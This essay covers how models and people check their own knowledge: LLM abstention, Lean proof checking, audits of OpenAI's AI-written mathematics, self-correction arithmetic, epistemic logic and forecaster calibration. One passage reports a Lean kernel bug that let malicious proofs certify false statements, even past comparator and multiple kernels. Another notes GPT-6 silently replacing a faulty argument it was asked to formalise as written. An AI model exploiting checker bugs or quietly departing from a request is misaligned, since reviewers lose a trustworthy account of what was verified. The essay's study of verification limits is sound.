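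Fan and colleagues also asked short questions about works of art and research papers, some obscure and some made up. The models abstained more often on the made-up ones. This may be because the training text contains a few traces of an obscure painting, enough to prompt a guess, but none of an invented one. If so, partial ignorance is again harder to recognise than complete ignorance. The result also suggests that a model that decides for itself when to search would be most likely to skip searching on the questions that need it.

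### Running the code

Some claims can be checked without reading and interpreting a source. If a model writes a program that calls `read_jsonl` in pandas, a popular library for handling data, running the program produces an error, however plausible the name looks, because pandas has no such function.

Running a program shows what it does on the inputs it received. A program that is supposed to average a list of numbers but only adds them up will run without an error, and it will give the right answer for a list with one number in it. To catch the mistake, someone has to write a test that specifies the correct result, and tests can also be wrong, as OpenAI found when it audited SWE-bench Verified.

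### What a proof checker establishes

In mathematics, a check can cover every case at once. In the programming language Lean, people can write both a mathematical statement and its proof. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps. The kernel applies the same rules no matter who or what wrote the proof, or how strange its ideas are.

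The kernel can't check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for whole numbers above zero when *n* is 3 or more. Someone might write this in Lean as a claim about all "natural numbers". But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false, though Lean will still accept it as well-formed.

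That slip is fairly harmless, because nobody will be able to prove the false statement. A misstatement that happens to be true is worse. If a theorem relies on a faulty definition that no object can meet, then any claim about every object that meets it is true, and Lean will accept a short proof of the theorem even though it applies to no objects.

So the length of the statement, including all the definitions it relies on, matters more than the length of the proof. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, with the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. No human could read it all. The statement takes one line. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* reports that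 it was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, and that Alpöge had not written it.

The company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, is harder to judge. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. In mid-November Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of those definitions. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it. That inference is reasonable, because a catalogue with a wrong entry would probably be false and so impossible to prove, but it is weaker evidence than reading the definitions would provide.

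Lean can accept a proof that doesn't establish its claim. The author can leave a gap with the keyword `sorry`, which makes Lean take a step for granted, or add an axiom that assumes the result. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a series of increasingly strict checks and recommends the strictest for any proof that might be malicious, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs. In this check, someone trustworthy writes the statement in a separate file. A program called comparator then confirms that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement, uses only permitted axioms, and is accepted by the kernel. At its strictest setting, comparator uses several independently written kernels.

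Kernels have bugs as well. On 28 July 2026 Lean's developers fixed one that let a malicious program get any statement accepted, even a false one, as The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains. The bug worked even against comparator. Another kernel, nanoda, did not have this bug but had a different one, and Ramana Kumar, who discovered the Lean bug, showed that a single proof could exploit both. Independent kernels therefore protect well against accidents, because two programmers seldom make the same mistake, but less well against someone looking for a weakness in each. The Riemann proof passed every kernel tried on it, and Xataka reports no sign that it exploits a bug.

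### Seven hundred papers at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model and covering 372 groups of results. About 45% came with some Lean code. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, citing Retraction Watch, reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which two others depended. OpenAI also corrected 14 manuscripts. It said its own audit had found the problems, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says that outside experts spotted the error.

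None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code, but this is only weak evidence that formal proofs are more reliable, because all three withdrawals resulted from a single mistake. If errors were equally common in papers with and without Lean code, a single error would still have fallen among those without it 55% of the time. The better reason to trust the formal proofs is that Lean's kernel rejects an argument that fails because of a wrong sign.

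A paper can also come with Lean code that does not prove its main result. According to the Xena post, about 38 of 290 results released with code had code that does not state the main theorem. One paper offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the same paper, so the Lean check does not establish the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that it did and released the code only as a companion to the paper, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that the check covered the conjecture.

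A written proof may differ from the formal one even when their main theorems match. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can "blow up" in finite time. It came with Lean code that passed the kernel. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the code with the written proof. One lemma in the written proof bounds a function's derivatives using derivatives of another function up to four orders higher. The closest result in the Lean code is weaker because it needs derivatives up to five orders higher, and it reaches its bound through a different series. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different estimate by a different argument.

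Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem is therefore secure, but the Lean check does not cover the lemma as the paper states it, so anyone who wants to reuse that lemma has to verify the written argument separately. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can resolve the ambiguities of mathematical prose correctly in every case, but this does not prevent a mathematician from checking the translation of a particular lemma.

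A formal theorem can also differ from what its announcement claims. In October OpenAI said it had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, part of another Millennium Prize problem. When the Lean code came out, the mathematician Peter Woit argued in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that it proves only a weak kind of existence, which the official description of the problem explicitly excludes unless it comes with further properties. No kernel can settle this dispute, because it is about what the theorem amounts to.

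### Correction with and without outside feedback

If a model can check an answer, it can also try to correct it. Whether this helps depends on where the check comes from.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 80 right, and then reviews all its answers with no new information. It repairs 6 of the 20 wrong answers but changes 8 of the 80 right ones to wrong ones. It ends up with 78, so the review has made things worse, even though the model repaired wrong answers at three times the rate at which it spoiled right ones. In general, if accuracy is *a*, the model repairs a share *c* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *d* of its right ones, review helps only when

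(1 − *a*)*c* > *ad*.

At 80% accuracy, *c* has to be more than four times *d*. At 95%, it has to be more than 19 times *d*, because there are more right answers to damage and fewer wrong ones to fix. If something outside the model sent back only the wrong answers, the right ones would be safe, and fixing wrong answers at the same rate would raise the score from 80% to 86%.

However, this kind of feedback can make a model look better at correcting itself than it is. Telling a model that its answer to a true-or-false question is wrong reveals the right answer, and with four options it raises the chance of a correct blind guess from one in four to one in three. Improvement after such feedback doesn't show that the model could have found its own mistakes. A compiler's error message reveals less, because there are usually very many other programs to try.

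Without outside feedback, mistakes can persist because a model builds on its own earlier text. Fan and colleagues found that between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappeared in later replies. On questions that required citations, the rate of faulty claims rose as the conversation went on. In programming, where nobody corrected the models either, the rate fell because later requests were narrower, such as fixing one function, and left less room for error.

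By late 2026, models could repair quite subtle mistakes when they had a strict standard to meet. Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 to turn a faulty proof into Lean code that would compile. The proof was of a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, but it wrongly factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 the original expression equals 1, while this factorisation gives −1. GPT-6 used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and produced a valid proof.

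The theorem was true and the new proof was sound, but the request was to write out the original argument, which was still wrong. A student who thought the successful check confirmed that argument would have kept believing the wrong factorisation.

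## The logic of knowing that one does not know

Compilers, proof checkers and cited sources provide external checks on an answer. Plato considered whether people could instead have a general knowledge of what they know and do not know, which would be more convenient.

### A science of science

In Plato's *Charmides* (Lamb's 1927 translation), Socrates discusses temperance, one of the main Greek virtues, with Critias, who says that temperance is knowing oneself. Under questioning, Critias refines this to a science whose only subject is science, including itself and the lack of science. A builder knows about houses and a doctor about health, but a temperate person would know what he knows and what he does not, and could judge the same of others. A city run by such people would make no mistakes, because they would do only what they understood and leave everything else to those who knew how to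 do it.

Socrates doubts that this knowledge is possible. Sight sees colours, and nobody has a kind of sight that sees only itself and other sights. Hearing, desire and fear also have objects other than themselves. Anything greater than itself would also have to be smaller than itself. Socrates allows that knowledge might be an exception, so he doesn't treat these comparisons as a refutation. *Perceptual Self-Consciousness and the Third Offering to the Savior* interprets them as a reason to look further.

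Plato then has Socrates grant that the science exists and ask what use it would be. People know health through medicine and building through the builder's art. Someone who had only the science of science would lack both, so he could tell that he knew something but not what it was. The same limit would apply when he judged other people's knowledge. Only another doctor can tell whether a man who calls himself a doctor really is one, because that requires judging whether what he says about health and disease is true and whether he treats patients correctly.

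It is hard to picture someone who knows that he knows something but not what it is. *Perceptual Self-Consciousness* suggests the example of a person who can't at the moment recall something he knows. But if he seldom manages to recall it, it is harder to say that he knows it.

Socrates' conclusion about doctors is too strong. A patient who can recognise recovery can count how many of a doctor's patients recover, without knowing how the doctor brings it about. A listener who knows no medicine can also notice when a supposed doctor contradicts himself, and so learn that at least one of his statements is false. But an impostor may be consistent, and a recovery rate doesn't settle whether the doctor is right about the next patient.

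### Two principles of introspection

Modern logicians ask the narrower question of whether someone who knows a particular thing, or doesn't, also knows that she does or doesn't. In epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, *p* stands for a statement and *Kp* for "she knows that *p*". The sign ¬ means "not", so ¬*Kp* means she does not know *p*, while *K*¬*p* means she knows *p* to be false. Logicians usually assume that people can only know truths, so *Kp* implies *p*. They also assume that she knows everything that follows from what she knows. No real person does, but the assumption separates the limits of self-knowledge from failures to draw those conclusions.

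Positive introspection is the principle that if she knows something, she knows that she knows it:

*Kp* → *KKp*

Negative introspection is the principle that if she does not know something, she knows that she does not know it:

¬*Kp* → *K*¬*Kp*

Jaakko Hintikka, whose *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) founded the field, accepted positive introspection and rejected negative introspection.

Negative introspection fails whenever someone mistakes a false belief for knowledge. Suppose Mia is sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia. It isn't, so she doesn't know that it is. But she thinks she knows, so she doesn't believe that she lacks this knowledge. Since knowing something requires believing it, she doesn't know that she lacks it.

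Better reasoning would not help Mia. She doesn't know that Sydney is the capital, so if negative introspection held for her, she would know, and therefore believe, that she doesn't know it. But she also believes that she does know it, so her beliefs would be inconsistent. Anyone with consistent beliefs who satisfied negative introspection could therefore never wrongly think that they knew something, so everything they thought they knew would be true.

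The principle works better for people who have no opinion. In *Ignorance of ignorance*, Kit Fine (2017) gives an everyday example. He doesn't know whether it is raining in London, and he knows that he doesn't, because he knows he lacks the evidence to settle it.

### Mr Magoo and the tree

Positive introspection seems safer, but the philosopher Timothy Williamson argued in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that it also fails, because most knowledge is inexact. Dutant, in *Inexact Knowledge, Margin for Error and Positive Introspection*, sets out the argument. Mr Magoo, who has poor eyesight, looks at a tree and can misjudge its height by an inch either way. The argument has six premises:

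1. **Height.** The tree is 100 inches tall.
2. **Some knowledge.** Magoo knows that it is not 0 inches tall.
3. **Margin for error.** If Magoo knows that the tree is not a certain number of inches tall, then it is not one inch taller than that either. If it were, he could easily have made the same judgement about a tree of exactly the height he ruled out, so his judgement would be too risky to count as knowledge. Magoo knows this about himself.
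4. **Inference.** Magoo knows what follows from what he knows.
5. **Truth.** Magoo knows only truths.
6. **Positive introspection.** If Magoo knows something about the tree's height, he knows that he knows it.

Magoo knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall and, by positive introspection, knows that he knows this. From his margin for error he can infer that it is not 1 inch tall. He now knows that too, and knows that he knows it, so he can infer that it is not 2 inches tall. After 100 such steps he knows that it is not 100 inches tall. This is a contradiction, because the tree is 100 inches tall and he can know only truths.

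At least one premise must be false, and Williamson gives up positive introspection. In his model, Magoo knows something about the tree's height if it is true of every height within an inch of the actual one. He knows that he knows it if it is true of every height within two inches, and each further layer requires the margin to grow by another inch. He therefore has 99 layers of knowledge that the tree is not 0 inches tall, but not a 100th layer. Dutant finds such results surprising because people can hardly tell these high layers apart.

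Cohen (2023), in *The Uncoordinated Teachers Puzzle*, replies that Magoo can use his margin for error only once. Cohen compares him to students who have two teachers. On Sunday, Aya emails them that there will be no quiz on Monday. Bob, who can't reach Aya, writes that there will be a quiz that week, and that if they know from Aya's message that there is no quiz on a given day, there will be none on the next day either. The students can rule out Monday and then Tuesday, but not Wednesday, because their knowledge about Tuesday also depends on Bob's message. Similarly, Magoo's margin applies to what he knows by looking. Once he has inferred that the tree is not 1 inch tall, he knows this partly by reasoning, and the margin for his eyesight no longer applies.

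Williamson thinks that knowledge gained by reasoning needs a margin too. Cohen grants this for the sake of argument but points out that different kinds of knowledge need not have the same margin. He doesn't rule out repairing the argument by using a new margin at each step. His reply blocks Williamson's argument but does not prove positive introspection.

Dutant rejects the margin premise because what Magoo can know depends on his estimate as well as on the tree's height. Suppose he estimates that the 100-inch tree is 101 inches tall. He would never give that estimate for a 99-inch tree, so he can know that the tree is not 99 inches tall, which the margin premise rules out. On this account, positive introspection depends on how well Magoo can tell what his own estimate is. If he estimates 100 inches, he knows that the tree is not 98 inches tall, but he wouldn't know this if he estimated 99.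 If he can't tell which of these estimates he has made, he may know that the tree is not 98 inches tall without knowing that he knows it. Positive introspection therefore holds only for some minds, so logic alone can't establish it.

### Fine's theorem

Where positive introspection does hold, it restricts what people can know about their own ignorance. Fine distinguishes several conditions, in which ∧ means "and":

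- She is **ignorant whether *p*** if she knows neither that *p* is true nor that it is false: *Ip* = ¬*Kp* ∧ ¬*K*¬*p*.
- She is **ignorant of her ignorance** if she is ignorant whether *p* but does not know that she is: *Ip* ∧ ¬*K*(*Ip*). Fine calls this Rumsfeld ignorance.
- She is **second-order ignorant** if she knows neither that she is ignorant whether *p* nor that she is not: *I*(*Ip*) = ¬*K*(*Ip*) ∧ ¬*K*(¬*Ip*).

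All three describe Mia. She knows neither that Sydney is the capital nor that it isn't, and she doesn't know that she is ignorant about it. She also can't know that she isn't ignorant, because that is false.

Fine proves that nobody who satisfies positive introspection can know that she is second-order ignorant about a particular question. The proof has four steps:

1. **Anyone who is second-order ignorant whether *p* is ignorant whether *p*.** Suppose she is not ignorant, because she knows *p*. By positive introspection she knows that she knows it, so she knows that she is not ignorant, and she is not second-order ignorant. The same holds if she knows that *p* is false.
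2. **She is also ignorant of her ignorance.** She is ignorant, by step 1, and the definition of second-order ignorance includes not knowing that she is.
3. **Nobody can know that she is ignorant of her ignorance.** Suppose she knew "I am ignorant whether *p*, and I don't know that I am". She would then know the first half. But what she knows is true, so the second half is true, and she does not know the first half. This is a contradiction.
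4. **So nobody can know that she is second-order ignorant.** If she did, she could infer by step 2 that she was ignorant of her ignorance, and by step 3 she can't know that.

For example, a student reads an exam question and thinks, "I can't tell whether I know this." If positive introspection holds, she can continue, "If I knew it, I would know that I did. I don't know that I do, so I don't know it." She has now learned that she doesn't know the answer, so she can now tell whether she knows it.

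The theorem limits what a person can know about her own present state. A friend can know that Mia is ignorant of her ignorance. If the friend tells her only that she doesn't know what the capital is, and she comes to know this, she still doesn't know the capital but now knows that she doesn't. She can then truly say that she used to be ignorant of her ignorance.

It follows that, for any question, she either knows the answer, knows that she is ignorant, or is ignorant at every level. In the last case, which Fine compares to "a black hole from which there is no epistemic escape", she can't tell whether she is ignorant, can't tell whether she can't tell, and so on without end.

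Step 3 is an instance of Frederic Fitch's 1963 result that nobody can know a truth of the form "*q*, and I don't know that *q*". Aldini, Graziani and Tagliaferri (2023), in *A Hierarchical Characterization of Ignorance in Epistemic Logic*, note that ignorance of a fact leads to a loop of further ignorance in Fitch's result, as second-order ignorance does in Fine's. Fine's proof uses the same *K* for knowing the answer and for knowing about one's own ignorance. Jie Fan (2024), in *Axiomatizing Rumsfeld Ignorance*, lets the two differ, so that one may require ruling out more possibilities than the other. Most of the earlier results still hold.

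They depend much more on which introspection principles hold:

| Principles that hold | Can she know that she is ignorant? | Can she be second-order ignorant? | Can she know that she is second-order ignorant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Positive only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Positive and negative | Yes, whenever she is ignorant | No | No |

With negative introspection, anyone who is ignorant knows that they are ignorant, so second-order ignorance cannot occur. The table has no row for negative introspection alone because, given the other assumptions, negative introspection implies positive introspection.

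If Williamson is right and neither principle holds, the proof fails at step 1. The exam student may then know that she can't tell whether she knows the answer, because she might know it without knowing that she does. People often say this about themselves and seem to be right, which is some evidence against positive introspection.

### Knowing that there are such cases

Mia can't identify a particular case of her own second-order ignorance. Fine proves that, for any finite list of questions, she also can't know that she is second-order ignorant about at least one of them.

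Suppose she knew that she was second-order ignorant about at least one of ten questions, and that the first was one of them. Then she could not rule out that she knows the answer to the first question. If she knew that answer, she would still know, by positive introspection, that she was second-order ignorant about at least one of the ten. She would also know that it was not the first, so it had to be among the other nine. Repeating the argument eventually leaves her knowing that she is second-order ignorant about a single remaining question, which the theorem rules out.

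This is hard to accept. Suppose Mia has confidently answered 1,000 quiz questions, and her confident answers are usually wrong 2% of the time. If her errors are independent, the chance that all 1,000 answers are right is less than two in a billion. Each wrong answer is a case of second-order ignorance, because she doesn't know the answer but thinks she does. A defender of positive introspection has to say that Mia can be almost certain there is at least one such case but can't know it. Others may take this as another reason to doubt the principle.

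With an endless list of questions, the argument never narrows to a single one, and she can know that there is some question on which she is ignorant without knowing it. Suppose that, whatever a hidden whole number n is, she knows only that it is at least n. If the number is 7, she knows that it is at least 7 but not whether it is more than 7. She can't tell that she is ignorant of this, because she can't rule out that the number is 8, in which case she would know that it was more than 7. If she noticed that "at least 8" was not among the things she knew, she could work out the number, but without negative introspection nothing guarantees that she will notice. There is a question like this whatever the number is, so she can know that there is one without knowing which.

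### Asserting what one cannot know

*We don't know we don't know* (Carrara, Chiffi and colleagues, 2019) accepts Fine's proof but argues that someone can still be justified in asserting second-order ignorance. In the paper's logic, an assertion is justified if a proof of it exists, whether or not anyone ever knows the proof. A proof that someone is second-order ignorant can exist, so the assertion can be justified even though she can't know that it is true.

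The reply depends on separating the speaker, an idealised figure, from the ignorant person, an ordinary inquirer. Carrara and colleagues concede that it would be puzzling if the two were the same person. The speaker is rather like Mia's friend, who can truthfully say what Mia can't know about herself, but this doesn't give Mia a way to find out.

They apply the idea of second-order ignorance to science, using research on smell as an example. Researchers long tried to explain smell with the methods that had worked for sight and hearing, and now think the brain must handle smell differently, though they have no idea how. But second-order ignorance better describes the earlier period, when researchers thought they had the right approach, than the present, when they know they are ignorant.

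### Questions that never came up

Mia has at least thought about the capital of Australia. A surgeon in 1850 didn't know whether a patient had type A blood, and he didn't know that he didn't know it, because nobody had yet discovered blood types. Economists call this unawareness, and it matters to them because people can't plan for or write contracts about possibilities that have never occurred to them.

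Economists usually describe knowledge with a state-space model. The model lists every state the world might be in, treats a statement as the set of states in which it is true, and specifies which statements a person knows in each state. Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, proved that such a model can't represent unawareness if it meets three conditions that seem reasonable:

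- If someone is unaware of a statement, she doesn't know it, and doesn't know that she doesn't know it.
- Nobody can know that she is unaware of a particular statement.
- If someone is unaware of a statement, she is also unaware that she is unaware of it.

They first assume that people know every trivial truth, meaning any statement that is true in every state. Suppose the surgeon is unaware of the statement "the patient has type A blood", and call the statement that he is unaware of it *u*. By the last condition, he is unaware of *u*, so he doesn't know that he doesn't know *u*. But nobody can know *u* in any state, so "he doesn't know *u*" is a trivial truth, and he therefore does know that he doesn't know *u*. This contradiction means that nobody in the model can be unaware of anything.

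Giving up the assumption that people know all trivial truths helps little. If people still know whatever follows from something they know, then a person who is unaware of even one statement knows nothing. Every statement implies the trivial truths, so if she knew any statement, she would know those too, and the contradiction would return.

Fine's logic also assumes that people know every logical truth, yet it allows second-order ignorance. The two results are compatible because Mia's condition differs from the surgeon's. If she were a perfect logician, she would know Fine's theorem, and so would know that she doesn't know she is second-order ignorant about Sydney. The surgeon has no concept of blood types, so he can't have any such thought about them. Later models, such as one by Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper (2006), represent unawareness with several sets of states, some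 of which leave out distinctions a person has never thought of.

### When the list is complete

Fine's theorem shows that a person can't always find her own ignorance by listing everything she knows. In the method he describes, if she knows that the list is complete, she can conclude that she doesn't know anything missing from it. For example, "I don't know whether Sydney is the capital" is missing from the list of things Mia knows, but she can't know that it is missing.

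Unlike Mia, a database can satisfy negative introspection. Suppose an airline's computer stores a list of the passengers on a flight. When someone asks about Jones, a program compares the name with every entry and, if none matches, reports that Jones is not on the list. If *K* means "the database contains this entry", negative introspection holds because the failed search establishes that the entry is missing. But this *K* no longer implies truth. If a clerk added Jones to the wrong flight, the program will find his name as easily as any other. Mia likewise has no trouble recalling, wrongly, that Sydney is the capital.

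To tell from a passenger list whether Jones is on the plane, an airline's program needs to assume that any statement its database neither contains nor implies is false. The computer scientist Raymond Reiter called this the closed-world assumption in 1978. It saves a great deal of storage, because the airline can list 180 passengers and leave out the billions of people who are not on board. If the list is complete and correct, the program can answer every question about who is on the flight and never has to answer "unknown".

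If the list is incomplete, the program can still detect which entries are missing, but it may draw false conclusions from their absence. A hospital's record may list no penicillin allergy because a nurse asked and the patient has none, or because nobody asked. Under the closed-world assumption, the program reports "no allergy" in both cases, and a doctor who relies on it may prescribe a dangerous drug. The hospital can avoid this by recording "no known allergy" when the patient reports none, and having the program answer "unknown" when the field is empty.

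Incomplete information can also lead to contradictions. Suppose a database records that Jones or Smith is on the flight, but not which one. The database neither contains nor implies that Jones is on board, so the program concludes that he is not. It concludes the same about Smith. Together, these conclusions contradict the original record.

An airline's passenger list can't show that it is complete. A note at the bottom that it is complete is another entry that may be wrong. The airline needs a separate check, such as counting the people on board and comparing that number with the number of names. But the totals would still match if one listed passenger had stayed behind and someone not on the list had taken the seat.

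## Whether a reasoner can judge its own reliability

An airline that checks its passenger list by counting the people on board relies on whoever counts them. A colleague can recount, but then the airline relies on the colleague.

### The problem of the criterion

The Pyrrhonian sceptics of antiquity built a general argument against knowledge on this difficulty. People disagree about almost everything, so anyone who wants to sort true beliefs from false ones needs a reliable method. But people also disagree about methods, and to find out which ones are reliable, one must already know which beliefs are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* reduces this puzzle, the problem of the criterion, to two assumptions:

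1. We can know that a belief from some source is true only if we first know that the source is reliable.
2. We can know that a source is reliable only if we first know that some of the beliefs it gives us are true.

Checking one source against another doesn't help, because the first assumption requires us to know that the other source is reliable before we use it, which would take a third source. Nobody has infinitely many sources, so we eventually have to return to one we have already used. Together, the two assumptions imply that nobody knows anything.

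Many philosophers therefore reject the first assumption. A child can see that there is a dog in the room without first establishing that her eyesight is reliable. But if sources can give us knowledge before we check them, it becomes suspiciously easy to learn that they are reliable.

### Roxanne's fuel gauge

Jonathan Vogel gave an example of this in 2000. Roxanne's car has a very accurate fuel gauge, but she knows nothing about its accuracy and believes whatever it shows. To test it, she sees that it reads "full", concludes that the tank is full, and notes that the gauge was right. She does the same when it reads "half full", and continues for weeks. The gauge gets a perfect record, so she concludes that it is reliable.

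Vogel argued against reliabilism, the theory that a true belief counts as knowledge if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne reads the dial correctly, the gauge is accurate, and generalising from many cases is usually sound, so reliabilism implies that she knows the gauge is reliable. Vogel thought this was absurd and concluded that reliabilism is false.

William Alston called this kind of reasoning epistemic circularity. Roxanne never uses "the gauge is reliable" as a premise, so her argument isn't circular in the ordinary sense, but she gets her premises by trusting the gauge. Alston thought nobody can avoid this circularity with basic sources such as sight and memory. To check whether people see correctly, we have to compare what they saw with what was there, and finding out what was there takes more looking. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid compared this to checking whether a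 man is honest by asking him.

A little probability shows what is wrong with Roxanne's test. By Bayes' rule, a test result multiplies the odds that the gauge is reliable by

(chance of the result if it is reliable) / (chance of the result if it is not).

Roxanne was certain to get a perfect record whether or not the gauge was reliable, because she used the same dial for the gauge's reading and for the level she checked it against. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and her record doesn't change the odds that the gauge is reliable. If she had checked the level with a dipstick, a gauge that was right only half the time would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of matching it 20 times in a row, so 20 matches would have been strong evidence that the gauge was more reliable than that.

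### Replies to circularity

Alston accepted that a circular argument can justify its conclusion. If sight is in fact reliable, the beliefs we get from it are justified, and we can use them to argue that sight is reliable. But he admitted that a crystal-ball gazer could say the same about crystal balls, so the argument doesn't help anyone decide which sources to trust. He argued instead that we can't investigate anything without some way of forming beliefs, and that we have no reason to swap our established ways for others that would be just as hard to defend. A sceptic can accept this practical defence, which Alston later gave up, because it shows only that trusting our eyes is sensible, not that what we see is true.

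Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem extends well beyond reliabilism. He said that any theory makes knowledge too easy if it lets someone gain knowledge from a source she doesn't know is reliable. Requiring her to know that the source is reliable isn't quite enough, because she might come to know this at the same time as what the source tells her, by the same reasoning as Roxanne's. Requiring her to know it *first* rules out that reasoning, but this requirement is the first assumption of the problem of the criterion. Philosophers seem to have to choose between making knowledge of reliability too easy and making it impossible.

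One possible solution comes from Fred Dretske and Robert Nozick, who held that someone knows something only if she would not have believed it if it were false. Roxanne's belief that her gauge is reliable fails this condition, because she would have given a bad gauge a perfect record too. But the condition also excludes some things that people seem to know by generalising from experience, as Vogel pointed out in 1987.

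We can sometimes detect a source's faults without an outside check. Alvin Goldman noted that if our eyes erred at random, we would notice because we would end up with many contradictory beliefs. We would not notice consistent errors. A fuel gauge that always shows a quarter of a tank too much, for example, would pass any test of consistency.

### The generality problem

Suppose Roxanne checks her fuel gauge against a dipstick 100 times. The gauge is right all 70 times on level ground and 25 of the 30 times on a slope, or 95 times in total. The tank is nearly empty in five of the checks on a slope, and the gauge is right in only two of those. She is now parked on a hill with the needle near "empty". The gauge's reliability could be put at 95%, 83% or 40%, depending on which checks she counts.

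All three figures are correct, but each describes a different class of readings, and Roxanne's present reading belongs to all three. Philosophers call this the generality problem. They usually raise it against reliabilism, because a reliabilist has to specify which class determines whether a belief counts as knowledge. Choosing the narrowest class doesn't solve the problem, because that class contains only the present reading. Its success rate is either 0% or 100%, and Roxanne can't tell which without already knowing whether the reading is right.

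Roush (2009), in *Second Guessing*, recommends using the most specific class for which one has data and reason to think that the defining features affect the outcome. Roxanne has reason to think that slopes matter, because fuel shifts in a tilted tank, but no reason to think that the colour of her coat does. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't specify how much data is enough. Roxanne's estimate is least certain for the class that best fits her situation. The standard error, a measure of how far a figure is likely to be off by chance, is about 22 percentage points for two out of five, compared with about 2 for 95 out of 100.

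### Forecasters who are certain of themselves

Beliefs usually come in degrees, and calibration is the natural test of how reliable such beliefs are. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days he gives a 30% chance of rain, on 70% of the days he gives a 70% chance, and so on.

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, asked what a forecaster should think about his own calibration. The forecaster is coherent, which means his probabilities obey the laws of probability, so nobody can offer him a set of bets that he considers fair but that would together be sure to lose him money. He is also a Bayesian, so he starts with a probability for every possible course of the weather and updates them by the same laws as he learns more. Each day he forecasts the next day's weather and then finds out what happened.

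Dawid proved that such a forecaster gives a probability of one to being calibrated in the long run. To see why, take the gap between the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain) and the forecast. If he says 30%, the gap is 0.7 if it rains and −0.3 if it doesn't, so by his own reckoning the average gap is

0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.

Whatever has happened before, the forecaster expects each day's gap between forecast and outcome to be zero on average, because if he had expected more rain, he would have given a higher forecast. To him, the gaps are like winnings in a fair game, and their average tends to zero as the days go by. The same holds for any endless selection of days, such as Mondays or days with a forecast near 30%, as long as each day is chosen using only what he knew the day before.

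Suppose that each day a forecaster names a temperature that he thinks the next day's maximum is equally likely to be above or below, and that the maximum is above it on 80 days out of 100. By his own probabilities, the chance of 80 or more such days was less than one in a billion. He may have been raising his estimates all along in response to his misses. But he must still consider whatever temperature he names for tomorrow equally likely to be too high or too low, so he can never think that his current forecast is probably too low, however often his past forecasts were.

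He also could not coherently correct his forecasts afterwards. If it has rained on only 20% of the days when he gave a 30% chance of rain, he might want to announce 20% whenever he arrives at 30%. But he already knew his record when he arrived at 30%, so he would be giving the same event two different probabilities based on the same information.

Dawid wrote that this shook his confidence in coherence as a universal standard. He thought people should treat their own probabilities as tentatively as they would a computer system's, and revise or replace them when they clearly fail. He admitted that doing so is incoherent and might not improve the forecasts. In a comment published with the paper, Joseph Kadane doubted that anybody could be the forecaster it describes. Such a person would have to decide in advance how to respond to every possible observation and every future discovery in meteorology.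 A forecaster who had done so would already have decided how to respond to a bad record, so it is unclear why he should change his mind when he got one.

### A Nature that spoils every forecast

Dawid wondered whether a coherent forecaster could be calibrated whatever the weather did. In 1985 David Oakes and Dawid showed that none could. *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (Belot 2013) gives a simple version of the argument, in which it snows if and only if the forecast chance of snow is below 50%.

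Suppose it snows whenever a forecaster puts the chance of snow below 50% and stays dry on all other days. He can't be calibrated on both groups of days. Oakes's *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* uses a less extreme case, in which the chance of rain depends on the forecast but differs from it. After a forecast of 70%, for example, the chance of rain is 30%.

This doesn't contradict Dawid's theorem, which is about what the forecaster believes. Under the snow rule, he gave each day's actual weather a probability of at most one half. He therefore gave the first 30 days' weather a probability of at most (1/2)³⁰, less than one in a billion, and the whole endless sequence a probability of zero. He is certain of being calibrated because he is certain that such a sequence won't happen.

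### Whether arrogance is mandatory

Belot proved that, in one mathematical sense, every forecaster is miscalibrated on typical sequences of weather, not only on those the hostile Nature produces. The proof uses a game in which two players take turns adding as many days as they like to a weather record. To ruin the forecaster's calibration, the second player applies the snow rule on each turn until the average gap is at least a quarter, either on the days with low forecasts or on the others. She gets infinitely many turns, so the forecaster never becomes calibrated, whatever the first player does. Mathematicians call a set of sequences "meagre", or negligibly small, if the second player can always keep the result out of it. For every forecaster, the set of sequences on which he is calibrated is meagre.

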